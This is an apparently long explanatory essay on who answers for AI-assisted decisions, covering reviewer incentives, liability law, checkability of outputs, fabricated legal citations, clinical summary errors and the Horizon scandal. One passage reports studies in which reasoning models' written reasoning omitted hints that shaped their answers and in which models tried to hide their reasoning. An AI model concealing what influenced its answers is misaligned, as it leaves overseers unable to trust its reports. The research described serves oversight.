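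In September 2026, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Eight days after that report, Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The investigation hasn't proved anything against the agency. But choosing an incorruptible "minister" does little to prevent corruption among the people who build and run it.

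Calling software a colleague may also affect how carefully people check its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,261 human-resources and finance managers five documents containing deliberate errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, some that an "AI employee" had, and others that a human employee had. Across the full sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on the main outcomes.

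The "AI employee" label did lower error detection among the 23% of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. Their detection rate was 7 percentage points lower, or about 16%, than with the "tool" label. They also assigned about 9 points less of the accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system, and asked others for additional review 22 points more often. The result is preliminary, the subgroup had only roughly 290 people, and organisations that put AI on their charts may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that an organisation can weaken review just by how it describes the system. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, quotes a manager who had an AI agent named Kevin. When something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

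### Could an AI system bear the consequences itself?

A fine deters people because they want to keep their money. An AI system that recommends benefit decisions owns nothing, so it can't pay a fine or compensate a claimant. Its operators can switch it off or retrain it, but they bear the loss. In an interview that Ta Nea quotes, Rama praised technology for having no friends and no fear of reprisals. Because it doesn't fear reprisals, nobody can hold it to account by threatening it.

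A legislature could change part of this by letting an AI system hold an insured fund and be sued for the harm it causes. The law already treats companies as legal persons, and in many countries a claimant can have a ship seized and sold to satisfy a claim. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for damage they cause.

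The best argument for giving AI systems legal personhood is that it would help injured people. Someone harmed by a system with a developer, a data supplier, an integrator and a deployer could make one claim against one fund, without spending years proving which company was at fault. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) adds that personhood could also deter harm. If future AI systems pursue goals of their own, it argues, letting them own property and make contracts would give them something to lose.

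But people would have to put the money in the fund, and a legislature can get the same result by requiring the companies to buy insurance. A separate legal person can also shield the company behind it. If the fund holds €100,000 and the harm comes to €1 million, the claimant may never recover the other €900,000 while the company keeps its profits. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned about this kind of abuse in 2017. The comparison with companies is also weak, because fining a company affects directors and shareholders who can change how it behaves. Salib and Goldstein's argument avoids that objection, but only for systems that have stable goals and respond to legal threats, which is a strong assumption to make about software that scores benefit claims.

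The European Parliament dropped the idea of electronic personhood in 2020, when it said that AI systems needed no legal personality. Even a well-funded electronic person would mainly solve the problem of compensation, and the claimant would still need someone with the authority to reconsider the decision.

### Holding a powerless reviewer accountable

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote that we normally hold people responsible for what a machine does if they know enough about it and can control it. A learning system changes its behaviour through experience, so its maker and operator may be unable, even in principle, to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible for actions they couldn't control. Society would then have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional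 ideas of responsibility leave nobody responsible for some harms.

The argument works better for individual outputs than for the decision to deploy. The benefits office can't predict which 20 of its 400 daily recommendations will be wrong, but if it has tested the system, it can predict that about 20 will be. It can therefore fairly answer for accepting that error rate and for how it looks for the errors. The law also holds people liable for risks they can't fully control, such as those of keeping a dangerous animal. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that control is meaningful only if the outcome can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for its effects. On that view, a gap in responsibility is a reason to redesign the organisation. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility,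 with many people responsible at once. That seems to describe the benefits office better, although a claimant may still find that none of those people will reopen the case.

When responsibility is unclear, it often falls on the person closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, a human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technical system, despite having limited control over it.

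One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the airspeed sensors. When their readings no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded, but cut out when the measured speed became too low for the computer to treat as valid. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

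The pilots made serious mistakes, which were the focus of much of the news coverage. Elish looks at how their working conditions made those mistakes more likely. Because automation did most of the flying, the pilots had little practice in flying manually at high altitude. It then returned control to them at the hardest moment, with confusing information. They formally had complete control, but only a few minutes to work out what was happening.

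A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how the same problem can reach criminal law. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on a safety operator to step in. US investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its failure to deal with operators becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She wasn't blameless, but Uber had designed a job that required her to watch for hours while almost nothing happened, and had made her attention the last protection against a collision.

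A benefits officer with 54 seconds per case is in a similar position. The officer's name is on the refusal, so later investigators will find someone who could have clicked "override". The organisation can then discipline the officer, hire a replacement and keep the same workload.

Reviewers who lack authority may also pay less attention. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a theoretical model by Susan Athey and co-authors in which people work harder to gather information when the final decision is theirs. An organisation may therefore do better by leaving the decision to a person even when the AI would decide more accurately. The model can't measure how large this effect is in a real office.

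### Can pay or penalties make reviewers vigilant?

Rewarding reviewers for right decisions, or punishing them for wrong ones, does less to motivate careful checking as an AI system improves. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that reviewers of a better system catch fewer errors for the same effort, so an employer has to offer them more to keep checking carefully. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational employer may therefore delay adopting the better system, stop paying for vigilance and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

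Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. They assume that:

- the employer can't observe how hard a reviewer works, and pays only according to whether the final outputs are right;
- the reviewer knows the system's error rate and cares only about pay and effort;
- more effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns;
- pay can't fall below zero.

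Let p be the probability that the AI output is wrong, as in the earlier identity, and let Δd be the amount by which careful checking raises the detection rate. Careful checking makes the final output right in an extra p × Δd of cases. If the reviewer values the extra effort at c, a bonus R for each correct output makes careful checking worthwhile only if R × p × Δd is at least c, so R must be at least c / (p × Δd).

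Suppose a benefits officer values the effort of careful checking at €0.50 per case, and careful checking raises the share of wrong recommendations the officer catches from 10% to 80%. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a bonus for each correct decision has to be about €14 to make the effort worthwhile for the officer. If 0.5% are wrong, the bonus has to be about €143. The office would have to pay that on nearly every case, because nearly every decision is correct, so it makes no sense to use the bonus to get €0.50 of effort.

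More complicated bonus schemes help but don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues show that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the minimum payment grows without limit as errors become rarer. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. At that rate, cutting errors from 5% to 0.5% raises the minimum by about 77% instead of multiplying it by ten. To pay for accuracy, the employer also has to find out which decisions were right, which is the job it hired the reviewers to do.

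Penalties don't easily get around this because of the assumption that pay can't fall below zero. A fine of €143 for each missed error would motivate the officer just as well as the bonus, and the office would seldom have to collect it. But employment law often restricts deductions from wages, and a reviewer can't repay the cost of a serious medical error. Harsh fines would also give reviewers a reason to reject every doubtful output or hide their mistakes. The assumption of pure self-interest is too pessimistic, since many nurses and caseworkers care about the people they serve. But the experiments described earlier found that holding people accountable doesn't reliably make them more accurate.

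Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the real cases and paying reviewers a bonus for correcting them. If planted errors made up 5% of the benefits office's cases, a bonus of about €14 for each one caught would be enough. This would cost around €0.57 per case on average, however accurate the AI system became. If reviewers can tell the planted errors from real ones, they will check only the planted ones. The scheme doesn't help if reviewers have no time to look or can't recognise an error.

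Penalties could instead target the company that provides the oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models a client who can't see whether a provider keeps skilled people ready to catch AI failures. A provider can make its claim credible by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails, because a provider without human backup would expect to pay that sum more often. The payment has to exceed the client's loss because the client can't always prove the failure. If the client can prove it 85% of the time, the payment needs to be about 1.18 times the loss (1 / 0.85). If provider and client check the work with AI systems built on the same underlying model, those systems may miss the same errors. If this makes proof 30% less likely, the payment needs to be about 1.68 times the loss.

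Courts may refuse to enforce such a promise if they consider it a penalty. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether the promised sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party receiving it. Bauer argues that keeping human backup available could count as such an interest, but only if enforceable promises distinguish good providers from bad ones. This condition is circular, because the promises can distinguish providers only if people expect courts to enforce them.

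In his calibration for England, the enforceable ceiling can settle at either one or four times the loss, with a tipping point at 1.77 times. If insurers withdraw cover and providers can no longer afford to pay 1.77 times the loss, the ceiling can fall to the lower level and stay there after cover returns.

This depends on strong assumptions. Courts in the model either recognise the interest and enforce the full sum or reduce it to ordinary compensation, and they recognise it only when such promises would distinguish between providers. Contracts always set the highest multiple the law might allow, and providers either maintain their human backup or abandon it. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calibrated the numbers from legal sources instead of estimating them from court outcomes, and knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. Whatever the numbers, a contract can promise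 a large payment for failed oversight without guaranteeing that the client will get it.

### Who pays under current EU law?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and its rules apply to products placed on the market after that date. A claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

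The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can blame a reviewer. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause the damage, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person. A company whose defective diagnostic software misses a tumour can't reduce its liability by showing that the radiologist missed it too, although it may recover some of the money from the hospital. The company can still argue that the software wasn't defective, because the instructions told users to check every scan. That argument is weaker if the company knew that nobody would have time to do so.

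The directive is of little use in the benefits office case. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. Someone who wrongly loses a disability payment therefore usually can't claim under it, and neither can a rejected job applicant.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped more with such cases by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Bauer notes that no successor is planned. Claimants now must rely mostly on national rules about fault, administrative appeals and discrimination law. They can also seek compensation under the GDPR if a breach of it harmed them.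 In most countries the employer, rather than the individual reviewer, pays for mistakes at work, although a doctor or other licensed professional may also face a personal claim or disciplinary proceedings. Some makers of autonomous diagnostic systems voluntarily accept liability for wrong diagnoses.

Liability rules can improve oversight only if they affect the party that can provide it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which making the operator of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. Liability can't give an overworked radiologist more time to check the AI's output, but it might lead a hospital to hire another radiologist.

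### What a valid assignment contains

An organisation can prevent both failures by writing down who answers for each type of decision before it starts using the system. The record needs five things:

- A name. "The claims team" isn't enough, because a claimant needs to reach a particular person, and a deputy when that person is away.
- Authority. The person can reverse an individual decision and pause the system without first asking the manager whose savings target depends on it.
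- Information. The person sees the evidence behind a disputed decision, and also complaints, successful appeals and changes to the software. Otherwise they may reverse one refusal without learning that an update caused fifty more.
- Time. The organisation takes other work away to make room for this task, and reconsiders the assignment when the number of cases grows. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* suggests asking who would review the additional decisions, stop the system and answer to the people affected if its use increased a hundredfold.
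- Protection when halting work. The organisation doesn't count a justified pause against the person's productivity, and treats a pause made in good faith as justified even if the system turns out to have been right. An officer who stops 400 decisions on a Monday because the refusals look wrong has to be able to do so without risking their job.

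## When can an AI output be checked?

An officer who stops 400 refusals because they look wrong needs evidence independent of the system to check them. Running the same software again may only repeat the mistake.

Outputs fall roughly into five grades, from the easiest to check to the impossible:

- Mechanical check: a program confirms the output by fixed rules. A proof checker such as Lean, for example, goes through a formal mathematical proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow.
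- Check against a source: the output refers to something outside the system, and the reviewer looks it up. A lawyer can search a legal database to see whether a cited case exists.
- Expert redoing the work: only another competent judgment can test the output. To check a diagnosis based on a scan, a radiologist has to read the scan.
- Later outcome: nobody can check the output when the system produces it, but events eventually show whether it was right. A lender finds out within a few years whether a borrower defaults.
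- Outcome never observed: if the lender rejects an applicant, there is no loan, and nobody learns whether that person would have repaid it.

Some claims in a document can be easier to check than others. In a legal brief, a clerk can look up whether a cited case exists, but it takes a lawyer to judge whether the case supports the argument. Even with a formal proof, a proof checker can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant to prove.

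The grade also depends on the workflow. If the disability-benefits office's screen links each recommendation to the relevant page of the medical report, an officer can check much of the recommendation against that page. Without the link, the officer has to assess the claim from the beginning.

### What a check costs

Suppose an officer needs 12 minutes to decide a claim unaided and 1 minute to read the AI recommendation. If the officer can only check the recommendation by assessing the whole claim, the work takes 13 minutes, one more than without the system. If the officer can check it against linked documents in 3 minutes, a claim with a correct recommendation takes 4 minutes. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and those claims need a full 12-minute assessment as well, that adds an average of 0.6 minutes per claim. The office then saves 7.4 minutes per claim, compared with 11 if the officer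 doesn't check at all.

When checking an AI output takes as much work as doing the task, either the system saves no labour or somebody skips the check. An office's productivity figures will therefore look best when nobody checks the outputs.

There are legitimate reasons to spend the 13 minutes. A hospital might use AI as a second reader while a radiologist still reads every scan, hoping to find more tumours. It shouldn't also expect to need fewer radiologists. An office can also fully reassess a random 5% of claims to estimate the error rate, adding about 0.6 minutes per claim on average.

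AI saves the most labour when an answer is hard to find and easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes seconds. Few consequential decisions about people are like this.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and the system rejects 300. The lender sees what happens to the 700 it accepts, of whom 630 repay and 70 default. The second row of this invented example is invisible to the lender:

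| | Repaid, or would have | Defaulted, or would have | Does the lender find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 accepted | 630 | 70 | Yes |
| 300 rejected | 180 | 120 | No |

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. The decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The system was right about 750 of the 1,000 applicants, or 75%, but the lender may conclude that it is 90% accurate because 90% of accepted borrowers repaid. The lender can't work out the true figure from its own records, which are consistent with any accuracy from 63% (if all 300 rejected applicants would have repaid) to 93% (if none would have).

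Adding a human reviewer doesn't solve this. An officer who approves the 300 rejections gets no feedback on them, so even after years of experience the officer may have learned little about which ones were wrong. The lender can't measure what share of the errors the officer catches either, because it doesn't know which outputs were wrong.

One solution is to accept some rejected applicants at random. Say the lender accepts 30 of the 300, and 18 repay while 12 default. It can then estimate that 60% of the rejected group, or 180 people, would have repaid. Because the sample is so small, the plausible range is about 130 to 230 people. If the lender loses €2,000 on a default and earns €300 on a repaid loan, the experiment costs €18,600. Repeating it every month for a year would narrow the margin of error from about 17 percentage points to 5, at a cost of around €223,000. The borrowers who default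 also end up with a debt and a damaged credit record.

The lender might still reject all 300 afterwards. At these prices, it needs 87% of a group to repay to break even, so it would lose money on a group in which 60% repay. But it would now know how many people its policy wrongly turns away. With enough data, it might also find a subgroup, such as people with short credit histories, who repay often enough to be worth accepting.

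Some decisions can't be checked by accepting people at random. A court, for example, can't release dangerous defendants by lottery to see who reoffends. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences in leniency between human decision-makers. Suppose a lender assigns applicants to its officers at random, and the most lenient officer rejects only 100 in 1,000. A system that would reject 300 of the same people must reject at least 200 whom the officer accepted, and the lender knows what happened to them. Because this method needs lenient officers, the lender stops collecting the records it would need once a single system with a single cut-off makes every decision.

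Unlike with loans, no later event shows whether refusing a benefit claim was right. Paying a random selection of refused claimants would not show whether they were eligible. The equivalent check is to have experienced officers reassess a random sample of refusals from the original evidence, without seeing the AI recommendation.

### Do explanations help?

Software suppliers often respond to these problems by adding an explanation, such as a list of the factors that most affected a score. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps decision-makers only as far as it lets them verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. This would explain why, in earlier experiments, people with an AI system and its explanations rarely did better than both the person alone and the system alone.

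An explanation works when it lets people check the output. If a system solves a maze and draws its route, anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. But when a benefits screen gives "work history" a weight of 0.3, the officer can't tell from this whether the claimant is too ill to work. A highlighted sentence in the medical report could help, though it may mislead if the next page contradicts it.

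In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test when people bother with an AI system's explanations. They started from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. When the mazes were harder, participants used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the system's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and again relied too much on the system. A bigger bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance. The researchers conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, so an organisation can reduce it by making checks easier. The benefits office would find it harder to copy the bonus, because it would first have to find out which decisions were right.

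Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways to judge whether someone relied on a system appropriately. The first is by outcome, meaning whether the person accepted the right answers and rejected the wrong ones. The second is by strategy, meaning whether relying on the system was reasonable given what the person knew. An officer who accepts every output of a system more accurate than the officer may have a sensible strategy, but catches no errors, so the office can't cite the officer's review as a safeguard.

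Language models can also write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of weights but can leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

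Both models are now well over a year old, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had much more trouble hiding their reasoning on tasks they could solve only by writing out the steps. Researchers may therefore learn a good deal from written reasoning about how a model handled a hard problem. Written reasoning is less reliable as evidence that no improper factor, such as a claimant's nationality, influenced a simple recommendation.

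Even perfectly honest reasoning wouldn't replace the medical report. It can help the officer find the right page, which is useful if the officer then reads that page.

### Invented legal citations

Lawyers can check a citation more easily than most AI outputs, yet many don't. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers for a man suing an airline used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a document citing at least six court decisions that didn't exist. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such incidents, the lawyers said their limited research subscription made federal cases hard to find. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fake cases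 instead of correcting the record.

The supposed copies are an example of a check that isn't independent. They gave the lawyers more text, but it came from the same source as the error. One search of a complete legal database would have given them better evidence.

Two years later, invented cases appeared in a court's own order. Nimat Shahid had asked a trial court in Georgia to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the proceedings. The court refused. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia found that the refusal relied on cases that didn't exist. It vacated the order, sent the matter back for a new hearing and penalised the husband's lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that a lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, which is common in American state courts.

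This order had nominally gone through several checks. A lawyer was responsible for the draft, the other side could object to it, and a judge signed it. Shahid's appeal exposed the fake cases. It happened again in Georgia in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, decided in June 2026, where the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the trial court's order. Berman (2026) reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that the appeal court called the practice "regrettable". Berman also points to a case in which a litigant had forfeited the right to complain that a court relied on fictional cases. An error that takes minutes to find can therefore become permanent if nobody looks for it in time.

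Charlotin's database contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. That is about five additions a day. Some are older cases he found later, and many involve people representing themselves. The count shows that the problem is common, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it leaves out fake citations that no court noticed and there is no matching count of correct AI-assisted filings.

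Specialised tools reduce hallucination but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. It also mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

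Checking that a cited case exists is separate from checking that it says what the brief claims. For a brief with 15 citations, the first check might take half an hour, and software such as Charlotin's automated reference checker can do much of it. The second means reading 15 decisions, which could take a day. Of the 18 problems that the database lists for *Mata*, ten are fabricated cases, one is a false quotation and seven are misrepresentations of case law. If lawyers rely on software that only confirms that cases exist, they may find fewer misrepresentations than before, because a brief full of real citations looks as if somebody has checked it.

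### What is missing from a clinical summary

Doctors increasingly use AI to turn a recorded consultation into a note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians compared 450 such notes with the transcripts. They found hallucinations in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences (1.47%) and rated 84 of those as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also wrongly left out the content of 1,712 of the transcripts' 49,590 sentences (3.45%), including 286 major omissions.

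These percentages sound low because they are per sentence. They amount to about one major hallucination for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three notes. The figures combine 18 configurations of the software, some much worse than others, so a well-tuned product could do better.

Omissions from an AI-drafted medical note are harder to catch than false statements, as are precedents missing from AI-drafted court filings. A doctor who reads "the patient has no allergies" can compare it with the recording, but has to remember the conversation or go through the whole transcript to notice that the note leaves out chest pain. Signing the note straight after the appointment helps because the doctor's memory, which is independent evidence, is still fresh. A colleague reading the note six months later doesn't have that evidence.

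Hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6% across studies, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patient safety. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which tested summaries of reports on stroke procedures, models hallucinated at rates of 23% to 25%. The most common error was naming the wrong side for a blood vessel, which could be dangerous but is quick to spot with the original report open. A hospital deciding whether review will work therefore needs to know what kinds of errors its tool makes as well as how many.

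### Horizon: when only one side has the records

The people the UK Post Office prosecuted over missing money couldn't check the evidence against them the way a lawyer can look up a case. The evidence came from Horizon, ordinary accounting software (not AI) that the Post Office introduced in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, were often held responsible when Horizon showed a shortfall. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that courts convicted more than 700 of them between 2000 and 2015. The Post Office knew Horizon had bugs that a subpostmaster wouldn't notice, but didn't tell the people it was prosecuting.

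Evidence that could have cleared the subpostmasters existed. Fujitsu, which ran the system, kept audit data that included the keystrokes from each branch. The Post Office could request this data and so check the output it relied on. The subpostmasters harmed by that output had no such access and practically could not check it. According to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, all they could do at trial was point to the shortfalls themselves.

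A change in the rules of evidence made this worse. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Solicitors Journal reports the barrister Paul Marshall's criticism that the change rested on the false beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that they cause most of them. In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon had been unreliable, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the remaining convictions.

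The presumption still appears to apply despite the scandal. The government's consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), closed that April. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. Her revised amendment in March would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or a court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she withdrew it after peers heard that the minister preferred to deal with the issue through the rules of criminal procedure. The bill became law without the change, and the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June, don't deal with computer evidence.

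A practical argument for keeping some presumption that computers work is that almost all evidence now passes through one, and trials would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every phone and till had worked. In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot replied with examples the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a statutory process for authenticating such evidence. He said these countries' criminal courts have not ground to a halt. Chakrabarti's amendment would also have limited the burden by requiring proof only when there was a reasonable challenge.

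Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how people harmed by a computer error could mount that challenge without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The benefits office could partly address this by giving claimants the documents and data behind a refusal. A claimant who sees that the system used someone else's medical report can prove the error in minutes, and has a stronger reason to look for it than any reviewer.

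### When unverifiability is a reason to stop

An organisation should stop using an AI system, or not start, if there is no independent check on its outputs before they cause harm and no later audit could reveal its error rate. A check beforehand can protect the claimant, while an audit at least lets the organisation learn how often the system is wrong and fix or withdraw it before it harms many more people. Without either, a reviewer's approval is no evidence that the output was right.

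The lender in the example meets this condition for its 300 rejections as long as it never learns what would have happened if it had accepted any of them. It can remove the condition by accepting a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject. The benefits office can do so by reassessing a sample of refusals, if it keeps the original evidence. Often an organisation could make an audit possible but doesn't want to pay for it, and the condition still holds if it won't.

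The rule is too lenient where the harm would be severe and irreversible. An audit showing that 5% of last year's operations were unnecessary doesn't help the patients who had them. In those cases, the output should be independently checked before anyone acts on it, even if the check costs as much as doing the work without AI.

Human decisions can fail this test too. Loan officers rejected people long before lenders used AI, and nobody found out which of those applicants would have repaid. This is a fair objection to treating unverifiability as a defect specific to AI. But officers at different branches make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one rejects may get a loan from another, whereas a single system can make the same mistake at every branch. The lender could use the same random acceptances to compare its old officers with the system, and may still find that the officers were worse.

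## What must a reviewer be able to do?

A link to the medical report protects a claimant only if the officer who opens it can tell that the recommendation is wrong. That takes three kinds of competence:

- Knowledge of the subject. The officer knows the eligibility rules and can read a medical report well enough to decide the claim without help.
- Knowledge of how this system fails. The officer knows, for example, that it misreads handwritten reports or tends to refuse people whose illness comes and goes.
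- Independent judgment. The officer can reach a view from the evidence and hold on to it when the screen shows a different answer.

Reviewers can understand the work without understanding the system, or the reverse. A caseworker back from a long absence may know the rules but never have seen the software. The engineer who trained the model may know its weak points but be unable to decide a claim. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that reads prostate scans, argues that overseers must understand both the system and the clinical workflow to know when to override.

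A job title doesn't show that a reviewer can do any of these three things. A senior benefits officer once met the standard for the job, but perhaps years before the office bought the software. An AI-literacy course teaches how such systems work in general, but little about the particular system the officer reviews. The laws described earlier require competence and training, but an office can hold all the certificates and still have nobody who would notice a wrong refusal. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Ben Green surveyed 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people largely can't do what the policies expect of them.

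### When does overriding help?

Even a competent reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose every claim should be either granted or refused. The system is right with probability a, the reviewer is right with probability h, and their errors are independent. They can disagree in two ways:

- The reviewer is right and the system is wrong, with probability h(1 − a).
- The system is right and the reviewer is wrong, with probability a(1 − h).

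When they disagree, the probability that the reviewer is right is therefore:

h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

In the disability-benefits office, the system is right about 95% of its 400 recommendations a day. Say the officers are right 80% of the time when they decide claims unaided:

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right (380) | 304 | 76 |
| System wrong (20) | 16 | 4 |

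The officers and the AI disagree on 92 claims a day, and the officers are right about 16, or 17%. If they always follow their own view, they correct 16 errors and create 76. The office then makes 80 wrong decisions a day, compared with 20 without any review. The earlier figure of 4 wrong decisions a day at a detection rate of 80% left out these 76.

The formula gives more than 50% only when h is greater than a, so a reviewer who always follows their own view improves the results only if they are more accurate than the system. If the system's accuracy rises to 99%, the officer is right in only 4% of disagreements. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes critics who argue on these grounds that a human reviewer adds noise when the AI is consistently better. The critics are right about reviewers who override the system whenever they disagree with it.

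The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that wrongly refusing a sick person does more than 4.75 times as much harm as wrongly paying a healthy one (76 divided by 16). Then an officer who disagrees with a refusal should grant the claim even with only a 17% chance of being right, assuming that figure holds for refusals alone.

### Extra information and selective overriding

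A reviewer who knows something the system doesn't is much better placed to correct it. Suppose a hospital letter arrives after the system has scored a claim. On such claims, the system might be right 70% of the time and the officer 95%. When the two disagree, the officer would then be right 89% of the time. An office that shows its officers only the information the system had loses this advantage.

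Officers can also override only when they feel sure. Suppose they feel sure in 12 of the 16 disagreements where they are right and in 6 of the 76 where they are wrong. They correct 12 errors and create 6, which leaves 14 wrong decisions instead of 20. Officers who are right 80% of the time have then improved a system that is right 95% of the time. However strong their confidence, this works only if they feel sure more than 4.75 times as often in disagreements where they are right as in those where they are wrong.

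Experiments mostly support this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone by about half a standard deviation. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by a similar amount. On average, people with AI still did better than people alone, so an organisation can truthfully report that the AI has improved its staff's work even when the AI would do better without them.

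Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They describe two experiments by Cabrera and co-authors, and the AI system was 73% accurate in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, so they must have recognised many of the pictures on which the AI's answer was better than their own.

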